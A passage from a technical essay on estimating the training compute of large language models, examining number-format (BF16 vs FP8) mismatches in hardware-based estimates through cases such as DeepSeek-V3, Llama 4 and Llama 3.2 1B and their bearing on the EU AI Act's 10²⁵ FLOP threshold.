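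Both MFU figures are shares of the BF16 peak, although DeepSeek ran most of the multiplications in FP8. Zhao and colleagues state the BF16 basis in their text, but their MFU table doesn't mention a number format. Dividing 385 TFLOP/s by 38.94% confirms the basis, since it gives 989 TFLOP/s, the H800's dense BF16 peak.

### The analytic count

The simple formula gives 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using 250 GFLOP per token instead gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 13% more.

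The difference comes from the attention operator, which takes about 31 GFLOP per token. The simple formula omits this because the operator has no parameters. The formula also slightly overcounts the rest, because each token passes through matrices with about 36.6 billion weights rather than 37 billion, so the net difference is 28 GFLOP.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula's result was only about 6% below the detailed count. The gap is larger for DeepSeek-V3 because its mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation done with parameters but not the computation used to compare tokens.

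The causal count leaves out attention to later tokens, in line with FlashAttention, a widely used attention program that skips most of that computation. The full count includes it, in line with Nvidia's Megatron software, and raises the total to 281 GFLOP per token, or 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the run.

The 385 and 432 TFLOP/s figures correspond to the same number of tokens per second and differ only in how operations are counted. The causal figure, 385 TFLOP/s, is the better measure of training compute.

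The 250 GFLOP figure excludes two smaller items. The extra module that predicts a further token adds about 10 GFLOP per token. To save memory, DeepSeek also recomputed the "up-projections" in each attention layer during the backward pass. These matrix multiplications expand compressed values to full size, and their dimensions imply about 7 GFLOP of repeated work per token.

| What the count includes | GFLOP per token | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
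|---|---|---|
| Active parameters only | 222 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Main model with causal attention | 250 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| The same, plus the extra prediction module | 261 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| The same, plus recomputation | 267 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Main model with full attention | 281 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |

The hardware-based estimate should be compared with 3.7 × 10²⁴, because DeepSeek's 385 TFLOP/s and 38.94% rest on the same 250 GFLOP per token.

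### The hardware-based estimate

Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.59 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds. The next table shows this figure multiplied by different pairs of peak throughput and utilisation rate.

| Peak (TFLOP/s) | Utilisation rate | Implied throughput per GPU (TFLOP/s) | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 989 (BF16) | 38.94% | 385 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,979 (FP8) | 38.94% | 771 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ |
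| 1,979 (FP8) | 19.5% | 385 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,725 (blended) | 38.94% | 672 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,725 (blended) | 22.3% | 385 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

The second row shows an easy precision mismatch to make. An estimator reads that DeepSeek trained in FP8, looks up the H800's FP8 peak and multiplies it by the MFU that DeepSeek's engineers published. Each input is accurate, but the result is twice the analytic count. Converting the MFU to a share of the FP8 peak (38.94% × 989 ÷ 1,979) gives 19.5% and removes the error.

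The run achieved 22.3% of the blended peak, which allows for the roughly 15% of operations that DeepSeek left in BF16 or FP32. The 22.3% figure is the best single measure of the run's utilisation, but it doesn't improve the compute estimate because the throughput of 385 TFLOP/s is already known.

With full attention, the blended peak is about 1,600 TFLOP/s and the utilisation is 432 ÷ 1,600 = 27%. Multiplying that 27% by the causal peak of 1,725 would give 466 TFLOP/s, which is 21% above the causal throughput. Likewise, using the BF16 peak and the full-attention MFU of 43.73% gives about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which agrees with the full-attention count rather than the causal one.

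### Why the agreement is partly built in

The match at 3.7 × 10²⁴ is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the MFU itself comes from an operation count. The hardware-based estimate multiplies the MFU by the same peak that Zhao and colleagues divided by, so the peak cancels:

GPU-seconds × peak × (tokens per GPU-second × FLOP per token ÷ peak) = tokens × FLOP per token

The right-hand side is the analytic count. If Zhao and colleagues had wrongly put the work at 300 GFLOP per token, both estimates would be a fifth higher and would still agree.

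The calculation tests whether the GPU-hours, token count and training speed are consistent. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.25 days. On 2,048 GPUs, that is 2.667 million GPU-hours, within 0.1% of the published 2.664 million.

Even this match may partly result from how DeepSeek calculated the total. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and 14.8 × 180,000 is exactly 2,664,000. DeepSeek therefore probably calculated the total from a steady speed instead of reading it from the cluster's logs. The later measurements also describe a steady speed. In each training step, the cluster took 19.926 seconds to process 62.9 million tokens, or 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens.

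A logged total would also include restarts and slow periods. DeepSeek reports that it never had to roll the model back and repeat work, but hardware failures could still have stopped the cluster. Any time lost this way would increase the true GPU-hours without changing the number of operations in the final training run.

Other evidence independently supports the estimate. DeepSeek released the model, so anyone can check the 250 GFLOP per token against its dimensions. The number of training tokens is harder to verify because it can't be inferred from the model's size. The GPU-hours give only a loose upper limit of about 66 trillion tokens, which assumes that every H800 ran at the blended peak throughout.

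*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that Nvidia's software trained DeepSeek-V3's architecture at 1,412 tokens per second per GPU on 1,024 H100s in FP8. DeepSeek's own speed works out at 1,542, about 9% higher. At the speed in the Megatron test, 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken 2.9 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek used H800s, which have slower links between chips, and wrote its own software to work around them. The comparison still makes DeepSeek's figures credible, because processing twice as many tokens in the reported time would have required more than twice the speed of the Megatron test.

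The same test provides a second check on the operation count. Dividing its listed throughput of 368 TFLOP/s by 1,412 tokens per second gives 261 GFLOP per token, which equals the causal count with the extra prediction module included.

The GPU-hours and token rate therefore support the claim that DeepSeek could have processed 14.8 trillion tokens on this cluster in about 54 days. They can't confirm the FLOP per token, which depends on the architecture. Readings from the chips' counters would test the whole calculation more directly, but DeepSeek hasn't published any.

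### Where outside estimates went wrong

The forum estimate that took 1,400 TFLOP/s as the H800's FP8 peak dates from soon after the model's release. It multiplied that peak by 2.8 million GPU-hours and 40% utilisation. The result is 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1.53 times the analytic count of 3.7 × 10²⁴. Three factors make up the excess:

| Input | Forum estimate | Value consistent with the published MFU | Effect on the estimate |
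|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 2.8 million | 2.664 million | 1.05 times |
| Peak | 1,400 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 1.42 times |
| Utilisation rate | 40% | 38.94% | 1.03 times |

Nearly all of the error arises because the forum author used an FP8 peak with a utilization rate typical of BF16 runs. That rate, 40%, is very close to DeepSeek's MFU against the BF16 peak, so using the BF16 peak would have given 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 8% too high.

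The error would have been larger with the right FP8 peak. At 1,979 TFLOP/s, the same calculation gives 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The GPU-hour total is slightly high because it covers more phases of training. The full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, including 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. An analytic count based on the 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens excludes those two phases, so the GPU-hour estimate should exclude them too. Neither total includes DeepSeek's earlier experiments.

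The mismatch also led the forum author to infer wrongly that DeepSeek had got 1.4 times as much compute from each H800 as most BF16 runs get from an H100. The actual throughput of 385 TFLOP/s is ordinary for a well-run BF16 job. The author also judged that DeepSeek-V3 had used about as much compute as Llama 3 70B, but by the simple formula, it used about half as much. The post gave the active parameter count and an approximate token count, which would have been enough to catch the error.

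Epoch AI made a similar calculation. In early 2025, its database table *Compute-intensive models* listed 4.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, the product of 2.788 million GPU-hours, 1,513 TFLOP/s and 30% utilisation. Epoch AI also gave an upper bound of 7.59 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on 50% utilisation, and warned that utilisation may be somewhat lower in FP8.

The entry names the SXM version of the H800, which Zhao and colleagues confirm DeepSeek used, but 1,513 TFLOP/s is the PCIe card's dense FP8 peak. That is half of the 3,026 TFLOP/s that Nvidia lists with sparsity for the H100 version of the card. Lenovo Press also lists 1,513 for the H800 PCIe card in BF16 with sparsity, so an estimator who finds the number in a table has to check both the format and the sparsity footnote.

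Epoch's estimate is closer because it assumed 30% utilization, compared with the forum's 40%. This implies a throughput of 454 TFLOP/s, 18% above the actual 385. The additional GPU-hours raise the total excess to 23%. With the SXM peak and the same 30%, Epoch's estimate would have been 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The database entry also includes the simple count of 3.2856 × 10²⁴ FLOP but doesn't use it as the headline figure, although Epoch AI generally prefers an operation count when the data allow one. The entry is labeled "Confident", which means a 90% interval of a factor of three either way, so an error of 23% is well within its stated uncertainty. However, the database also uses the headline figure in its estimate for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. It adds 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning to V3's 4.56 × 10²⁴ and arrives at 5.17 × 10²⁴. Starting from 3.7 ×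 10²⁴ would give 4.3 × 10²⁴.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an essay from early 2025, works in the opposite direction, calculating utilisation from an operation count rounded to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes PCIe cards with a peak of about 1,500 TFLOP/s and gets an MFU of about 23%. The essay calls this unspectacular and suggests the real mystery is why the run was so expensive.

Much of that impression depends on the choice of peak. With the simple operation count, the MFU is 23% of the PCIe card's FP8 peak, 17% of the SXM module's FP8 peak and 35% of the SXM module's BF16 peak. Including attention raises the last figure to 39%. The essay could have compared the 23% with other FP8 runs, but comparing it with the usual 30–50% for BF16 runs makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was.

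The essay is still right that a mixture-of-experts model is hard to train efficiently. If the cluster had sent each token to eight experts in 16-bit form over its slower network, one set of transfers in the forward pass alone would have taken more than 11 days. DeepSeek cut this traffic by sending the values in FP8 and limiting each token to four of the cluster's eight-GPU servers. Even so, its chips spent about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step waiting for work from other chips.

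Baobao Algorithm Notes, a technical blog, came closest to DeepSeek's published MFU of 38.94%. Its post *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3* counted operations layer by layer, using the model's layer sizes and other public information, and calculated an MFU of about 37%. This has to be a share of the BF16 peak, because if it were a share of the FP8 peak, the reported speed would imply about 475 GFLOP per token, nearly twice the detailed count.

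The PCIe figure also appears in later work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses an H800 peak of 989 TFLOP/s for BF16 runs and 1,513 TFLOP/s for FP8 runs. The first is for the SXM module and the second is for the PCIe card, so the ratio of FP8 to BF16 peaks appears to be 1.53 instead of 2. The paper uses the FP8 figure for only one model, MiniMax-M2, and to calculate cost rather than compute.

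### An estimate without the published MFU

Most developers don't publish an MFU, so estimators usually have to assume one. Without a reported MFU for DeepSeek-V3, an estimator could have started from a typical BF16 rate of 40%. The few published comparisons for mixture-of-experts models suggest that FP8 makes training 1.0 to 1.2 times as fast. Since the FP8 peak is twice the BF16 peak, the estimate would have been 20–24% of the FP8 peak.

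| Assumed speed-up from FP8 | Share of the FP8 peak | Throughput per GPU (TFLOP/s) | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20% | 396 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.2 | 24% | 475 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.3 (general default) | 26% | 514 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.0 (rate left unconverted) | 40% | 792 | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |

The range for mixture-of-experts models is 3% to 23% above the analytic count, most likely because 40% was too optimistic as a BF16 rate for this model and cluster. DeepSeek's 38.94% already includes whatever speed it gained from FP8. If FP8 made training 1.2 times as fast, the same run would have reached only about 32% in BF16. DeepSeek hasn't published a BF16 speed for V3, but *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that training the same architecture on 256 GB200s was 1.22 times as fast in MXFP8 as in BF16.

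## Finding the cause when the two estimates disagree

A twofold gap between compute estimates for DeepSeek-V3 was easy to trace to the number format because DeepSeek's engineers stated which peak throughput they had used. Most developers publish less, and several other mistakes also make estimates differ by a factor of about two. An estimator who assumes the format is the cause without checking may replace a correct peak with a wrong one.

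A good starting point is the implied utilisation, the rate that would make the hardware-based estimate equal the analytic count:

Implied utilisation = analytic count ÷ (GPU-seconds × dense peak)

### Testing each format

The test takes five steps:

1. Make sure that the GPU-hours and the tokens cover the same phases of training.
2. Divide the analytic count by the GPU-seconds to get the implied throughput per GPU.
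3. Divide this throughput by the chip's dense peak in each format it supports.
4. Discard any format whose implied utilisation is higher than the chip can sustain.
5. Check whether the gap between the two estimates is small enough for a precision mismatch to explain.

For an H100, the results of steps 2 to 4 fall into these ranges:

| Implied throughput (TFLOP/s) | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak | Interpretation |
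|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,979 | above 200% | above 100% | at least one input is wrong |
| 989–1,979 | 100–200% | 50–100% | BF16 is impossible if the inputs are right |
| 813–989 | 82–100% | 41–50% | BF16 is very unlikely |
| 600–813 | 61–82% | 30–41% | FP8 is more likely |
| 200–600 | 20–61% | 10–30% | either format is possible |
| Below 200 | below 20% | below 10% | the run was slow or an input is wrong |

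The H100's best sustained speed in pure BF16 matrix multiplication is 813 TFLOP/s. The 600 TFLOP/s boundary is less strict because it is based on the highest utilization rate for large runs in Epoch AI's older guide, 62%, which a developer with excellent software might exceed.

The test can rule out BF16 but can rarely rule out FP8. Since FP8 rarely makes a whole run more than 1.5 times as fast, most FP8 runs on H100s should stay below about 600 TFLOP/s, a range that a fast BF16 run could also fall in. At 385 TFLOP/s, for example, DeepSeek-V3's training run would have looked like a normal BF16 run if DeepSeek hadn't disclosed the format.

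A low utilisation figure is even harder to interpret, because the cause may have nothing to do with the number format. The chips may have waited for data or for each other, the GPU-hours may include other work, or the analytic count may leave out operations. The Italian company Engineering Group trained its language model EngGPT2 on A100s and calculated utilisation against the same 16-bit peak in each phase. In *EngGPT2* (2026), Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues report utilisation of 21% in pre-training, 14% in training on long texts and 8% in "mid-training", an intermediate phase on selected data. They attribute the 8% to extra processing of the data during training.

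In step 5, the peak ratio is the largest gap that confusing BF16 with a narrower format can cause, which is a factor of 2 on an H100, 4 on a B200 and 6 on a B300. If the gap is larger, at least part of it must have another cause.

Combining an FP8 peak with a BF16 utilization rate makes the hardware-based estimate too high. An estimate below the analytic count points to the opposite mistake, a BF16 peak combined with an FP8 utilization rate.

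### Other errors of similar size

Most of the errors in the next table make the hardware-based estimate too high relative to the analytic count, as the FP8 peak does.

| Error | Hardware-based estimate ÷ analytic count | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse peak used as the dense peak | 2 times too high | Read the datasheet's footnote on sparsity |
| Multiply-add counted as one operation in the analytic count | 2 times too high | Divide the forward-pass count per token by the active parameters; the result should be about 2 |
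| Recomputation included in the utilisation rate | up to 1.33 times too high | Find out whether the rate is an MFU or a hardware-counter reading |
| Total parameters used instead of active ones | too low by total ÷ active | See whether the implied utilisation is above 100% |
| Attention left out for long texts | too high, more so for longer texts | Compare the text length with 12 times the model's width |
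| GPU-hours include a teacher model's work | too high, depending on the teacher's size | Look for separate GPU-hours for the teacher |
| GPU-hours include failed or experimental runs | too high by any amount | Multiply the number of GPUs by the length of the final run |

An estimator who used 1,979 TFLOP/s for an H100 could have taken either its sparse BF16 peak or its dense FP8 peak. For a BF16 run, the correction is the same either way. For an FP8 run, 1,979 is the right peak, and the estimator should check the utilisation rate instead.

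The mistake of counting a multiply-add as one operation usually comes from software. Epoch AI found that profilers, the programs that count a model's operations, can be very inaccurate because they miscount some operations and skip others that their developers never implemented. Most of the profilers it tried gave wrong results when they included the backward pass. It is safer to profile only the forward pass and multiply by three. For a model with 20 billion active parameters, the forward pass should take about 40 GFLOP per token, plus attention. If the profiler gives 20, it is counting each multiply-add as one operation.

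Recomputation can cause a twofold gap only in combination with another error. If a developer recomputes the whole forward pass, reports a hardware-counter reading and includes 50% more GPU-hours than the final run took, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.33 × 1.5 ≈ 2. Using an H100's FP8 peak for a BF16 run produces the same gap.

For a standard dense model, attention adds roughly this fraction to the simple count:

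Extra share from attention ≈ text length ÷ (12 × width)

The width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. With a width of 4,096, attention adds about 17% to the operation count for texts of 8,192 tokens, but for texts of 131,072 tokens it takes 2.7 times as many operations as everything else. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a similar rule but compare a twelfth of the text length with the number of parameters instead of the width. Almost every language model passes that test, including ones for which attention takes a large share of the operations.

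In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The usual formula counts only the student's compute, but the GPU-hours may also include the teacher's. The teacher needs only a forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, while training the student takes 6. A teacher with three times as many active parameters as the student therefore doubles the total.

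Failed and experimental runs have no typical size. If a developer reports 1.4 million GPU-hours and says the final run used 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, that run accounts for only 720,000 of those hours. The analytic count covers only the final run, and Epoch AI also recommends leaving earlier trial versions out of the total.

Sometimes an estimator uses a high peak throughput on purpose. When a GPU trains one model in FP16 while running another in FP8, its utilisation figure doesn't separate the two. Erben and colleagues advise using the narrowest format's peak then, and accept that this may overestimate the compute. On an H100, this choice could double the estimate for the FP16 work. A reader of a regulatory filing should therefore check whether the developer followed this advice.

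### When two errors cancel

Two estimates can also agree because errors in one of them cancel out. In the earlier example, 1,000 H100s train a model for 30 days at about 400 TFLOP/s each, for a total of 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose the run is in BF16 and the developer's software counts each multiply-add as one operation, so it reports an MFU of 20% instead of 40%. An estimator who multiplies this 20% by the FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s gets the right total from two wrong inputs. If a reviewer then corrects only the peak, the estimate drops to half the true value.

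Errors are harder to notice when they change both estimates by the same factor, because the estimates still agree. Suppose the run is in FP8 and reaches 20% of the FP8 peak. An estimator who applies the 20% to the BF16 peak gets 0.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the analytic count treats each multiply-add as one operation, it also comes to 0.5 × 10²⁴, and both estimates are half the true value. The implied utilisation doesn't reveal the problem either, because it corresponds to 198 TFLOP/s, a believable speed for an H100. The estimator can find these errors only by checking the definition behind each input, even when the results match.

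### How far apart the two methods usually are

Some disagreement is normal. When Epoch AI compared the two methods on a few models, the estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues, in a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, compared the methods on 23 models from Epoch's database whose developers had disclosed enough information for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

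By that standard, a gap of 2 is unremarkable because it is less than one standard deviation above the average. Using the FP8 peak with an unadjusted BF16 rate for an FP8 run typically produces an error of about 1.5, which is even closer to the average. An estimator therefore can't identify an FP8 mismatch from the size of the gap. A gap of 4 or 6, which an FP4 mismatch could cause, would stand out.

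The spread is also wide for such a small average. If Erben and colleagues always divided the larger estimate by the smaller, no ratio could be below 1, and at least one model's estimates must have differed by a factor of about 2.5. They don't break the results down by number format, so the comparison doesn't show whether a wrong peak caused any of the larger gaps.

The two sets of estimates also fit closely, with a reported R² of 0.897. R² measures how well one set predicts the other. It would be just as high if every hardware-based estimate were twice as large, so it is not evidence that the peak FLOP/s values were right.

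Erben and colleagues propose taking the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. When the estimates differ by a typical factor of 1.4, the mean differs from each by a factor of about 1.18. Averaging is sensible if both estimates have random errors, but it only partly corrects a known mistake, so it is better to look for the cause first. For example, if the hardware-based estimate is twice too high and the analytic count is right, the geometric mean is still 41% too high.

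### EngGPT2: a chip that rules out FP8

EngGPT2 is a simple case because it was trained on A100s, which can't multiply FP8 numbers. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report about 235,000 GPU-hours for pre-training and calculate 5.5 × 10²² FLOP using a 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s and an MFU of 21%. The model has about 3 billion active parameters out of 16 billion and was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, so the analytic count is 4.5 × 10²² FLOP.

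The gap is 23%, and the implied utilisation is 17% instead of 21%. Rounding explains part of the gap. The report also states that 20.27% of the parameters are active, or about 3.2 billion, and using that figure narrows the gap to roughly 15%. Attention could account for much of the rest, especially since Engineering Group built its training software on Megatron, which uses the full attention count.

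If someone had used 624 TFLOP/s instead, the hardware-based estimate would have been about 2.5 times the analytic count. The 624 could have come from the datasheet's sparse 16-bit figure or its INT8 row, but not from an FP8 peak, so switching to a different floating-point format would have been the wrong correction.

### Llama 4: known format, unexplained gap

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (April 2025) announced three mixture-of-experts models: Scout, Maverick and the much larger Behemoth, which was still training. It describes FP8 as part of Meta's approach to efficient training but reports a speed only for Behemoth, which reached 390 TFLOP/s per GPU on 32,000 GPUs.

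Meta's model card gives the GPU-hours for the two smaller models, all on H100s. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces the card's table. The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models quotes the same hours and the token counts, but gives Meta no credit for disclosing training compute because the company didn't state a figure in FLOP.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours | Analytic count (FLOP) | Throughput per GPU (TFLOP/s) | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
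|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | about 40 trillion | 5.0 million | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 227 (implied) | 23% | 11% |
| Maverick | 17 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.38 million | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 262 (implied) | 26% | 13% |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | not published | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 390 (reported) | 39% | 20% |

Behemoth's token count is an assumption based on Meta's statement that the overall training data exceeded 30 trillion tokens. A commenter in the forum thread *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* also estimated about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and remarked that FP8 delivers twice as many FLOP/s per chip. FP8 does double the peak, but Behemoth's 390 TFLOP/s is almost the same as DeepSeek-V3's 385, and a BF16 run could easily reach that rate.

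All three speeds are possible with either BF16 or FP8, so they could not have identified the format, and the evidence for FP8 is Meta's own statement. Meta also offers Maverick's weights in FP8, but *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on the models, describes these as a quantised version, which means Meta converted them after training.

Multiplying Scout's GPU-hours by the FP8 peak and 40% utilisation gives 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3.5 times the analytic count. A precision mismatch can explain a factor of 2 at most. Using the BF16 peak lowers the estimate to 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still 1.75 times the analytic count. Evidently, Scout's training ran more slowly than 40% utilisation implies, or its GPUs did work that the simple formula leaves out.

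Attention may be one source of the missing work. Meta reports pre-training Scout on texts of up to 256,000 tokens. If twelve layers with a width of 5,120 compared each token with all the earlier ones in a text that long, they would add about 97 GFLOP per token, nearly as much as the 102 GFLOP from the active parameters. That would raise the implied throughput to about 440 TFLOP/s. However, Meta describes extending the text length as part of mid-training, so probably only a fraction of the 40 trillion tokens were in texts that long.

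Distillation could also explain the disagreement for Maverick, because Behemoth served as its teacher. A forward pass through Behemoth takes 576 GFLOP per token, compared with 102 for training Maverick. If Maverick's GPU-hours included teacher passes for 9% of its tokens, the GPUs would have been running at 390 TFLOP/s, the same speed as in Behemoth's training. Meta obtained most of the teacher's outputs during Behemoth's own training and ran extra passes only for new data. Meta doesn't state which model's GPU-hours include those extra passes.

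The Llama 4 models also show how a wrong input can seem to prove that a run used FP8. Scout has 109 billion total parameters. Counting all of them, instead of only the active ones, gives 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an implied throughput of 1,453 TFLOP/s. That is 147% of the BF16 peak but only 73% of the FP8 peak, so BF16 would appear impossible. For Maverick, with 400 billion total parameters, the same mistake is easier to notice because it implies a throughput three times the FP8 peak, which is impossible in either format.

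Making both mistakes would give estimates for Scout of 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the total parameters and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the FP8 peak. These differ by less than a factor of two, which is within the normal range. Both exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while the count based on active parameters is less than half the threshold.

### Model H: a gap too large for precision

The European Commission's example with 370,000 H100-hours is an unnamed language model, "Model H", with 1 billion parameters. The Commission's estimate of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP uses the 50% utilisation from another of its examples, an image model.

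Model H is almost certainly Llama 3.2 1B, because Meta's model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, gives the same number of GPU-hours on the same type of chip. The card also gives an exact size of 1.23 billion parameters and a training set of up to 9 trillion tokens. The analytic count is therefore 6 × 1.23 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10¹² ≈ 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of the Commission's estimate.

The implied throughput is 50 TFLOP/s, or 5% of the BF16 peak and 2.5% of the FP8 peak. Switching to the FP8 peak while keeping 50% utilisation would widen the gap from a factor of 10 to a factor of 20. The only H100 peak low enough to close the gap is ordinary FP32, at 67 TFLOP/s, but a large developer would have little reason to train that slowly, and Meta refers to the model's checkpoints as BF16.

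Distillation is probably not the cause, because the 370,000 GPU-hours for the 1B model appear to exclude running the teacher models. Meta used outputs from Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as training targets. Forward passes through both teachers take 156 GFLOP per token, 21 times as much as training the 1B model. But the model card lists the 86,000 GPU-hours for generating these outputs in a separate column, and Meta's reported total of 916,000 is the sum of those hours, the 370,000 for the 1B model and the 460,000 for the 3B model.

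The 3B model offers a better clue because it has 2.6 times as many parameters as the smaller model but took only 1.24 times as many GPU-hours. If both models trained on 9 trillion tokens, the extra 90,000 GPU-hours account for about 1.1 × 10²³ additional FLOP. That is 330 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 33% of the BF16 peak, which is an ordinary speed. This suggests that each model's total includes roughly 310,000 GPU-hours that don't depend on its size.

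Two models are too few to establish such a pattern, and the card doesn't give the cause. Loading the teachers' outputs for every token could have left the GPUs idle at times. The hours might also include work on a larger network, because Meta made the small models by pruning, which means removing parts of a bigger model and training the rest. The analytic count would be about right in the first case but too low in the second, because the larger network needed more operations per token.

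The Commission treats 10²³ FLOP as an indication that a language model is general-purpose, and it included Model H among the examples supporting that threshold. Model H is well above the threshold by the hardware-based estimate but below it by the analytic count.

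## Reporting an estimate when the number format is unknown

Meta published token counts for Llama 4 and Llama 3.2, which made it possible to check the GPU-hour estimates for those models. Developers of closed models often disclose neither the token count nor the number format. An estimator then has no analytic count that would reveal a precision mismatch, and has to work out and report how much the unknown format could change the estimate.

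Developers rarely disclose their training format, so Pilz and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared supercomputers. They used 16-bit speeds by default because using each machine's highest speed in any format would have credited systems from the early 2020s with 8-bit performance that few developers used for training at the time. They acknowledge that 16-bit figures omit the speed companies have since gained from narrower formats. An estimator can quantify that gain for a single training run.

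### How much uncertainty the format adds

When an estimator multiplies a lower format's peak by the adjusted utilisation rate, the peak ratio cancels:

Estimate for the lower format = BF16 estimate × realised speed-up

Not knowing whether an H100 run used BF16 or FP8 therefore adds uncertainty of a factor of about 1.3, or at most 1.5 on the published evidence, even though peak throughput differs by a factor of 2. For FP4 on Blackwell chips, we use Hu's measured speed-ups of 1.44 to 2.01 instead of the peak ratio of 4.

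This works only if the utilisation rate comes from BF16 runs. If a developer reports an MFU of 35% on H100s without naming the format or the peak throughput, the achieved throughput could be 346 or 693 TFLOP/s, and the estimate is again uncertain by a factor of 2. The lower figure is more likely, since few published FP8 runs on H100s come close to 693 TFLOP/s, but the estimate should include both.

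### A run near the EU threshold

Suppose that a closed model took 6 million H100-hours, or 2.16 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds, and that nothing else about the training is public.

| Assumption | Throughput per GPU (TFLOP/s) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 at 40% utilisation | 396 | 8.5 × 10²⁴ |
| FP8, 1.3 times as fast (26% of the FP8 peak) | 514 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| FP8 peak with an unadjusted 40% | 792 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

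The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP lies between the BF16 estimate and the adjusted FP8 estimate. The last row contains a precision mismatch, so it doesn't belong in the range.

At 40% utilisation, the number format affects whether an H100 run reaches the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold only if the run took between 5.4 and 7.0 million GPU-hours. The lower figure assumes FP8 with a speed-up of 1.3, and the upper assumes BF16. Using the unadjusted FP8 peak would reduce the lower figure to 3.5 million hours. The range would then include Llama 4 Scout, which took 5.0 million hours but used only about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the analytic count.

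To combine the two plausible estimates, the estimator needs a probability for each format. If FP8 adoption follows that of earlier formats, about half of new models will use it in 2026 or 2027, so 50% each is a reasonable starting point for an undisclosed run from 2026. The weighted average is 0.5 × 8.5 × 10²⁴ + 0.5 × 1.11 × 10²⁵ ≈ 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Evidence about the developer, such as an earlier report that describes FP8 training, should shift the weights. The average exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP when the probability of FP8 is above about 57%.

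An average slightly below the threshold is a poor guide to whether the model is above it, especially as the utilisation rate is also uncertain. The next table uses BF16 utilisation rates of 30%, 40% and 50%, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 respectively.

| BF16 utilisation | Probability | Compute if BF16 (FLOP) | Compute if FP8 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 8.3 × 10²⁴ |
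| 40% | 50% | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 25% | 1.07 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

The chance of exceeding the threshold is 25% if the run used BF16 and 75% if it used FP8, or 50% overall. With the unadjusted FP8 peak, every FP8 case would exceed the threshold, which would raise the overall chance to about 63% and the average to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

In this example, learning the utilisation rate could be more useful than learning the format. The model is below the threshold at 30% utilisation and above it at 50%, whichever format was used. An outsider who can ask the developer only one question should therefore ask for the achieved throughput per GPU, which makes the format irrelevant.

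The published range should also allow for uncertainty about the speed-up. With 50% utilisation and a speed-up of 1.5, the upper end rises to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fair estimate is 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with a range of 6.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ and a roughly even chance that the true figure exceeds 10²⁵.

### Taking apart a range for Claude 3.5

For most closed models, even the GPU-hours are a guess. In early 2025, a forum commenter estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 had taken between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train, with 4 × 10²⁵ as the best guess. The starting point was a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The commenter listed the assumptions behind each end, so the range can be recalculated:

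| Input | Low end | High end | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the run | $40 million | $80 million | 2 |
| Price of an H100-hour | $4 | $2 | 2 |
| GPU-hours (cost ÷ price) | 10 million | 40 million | 4 |
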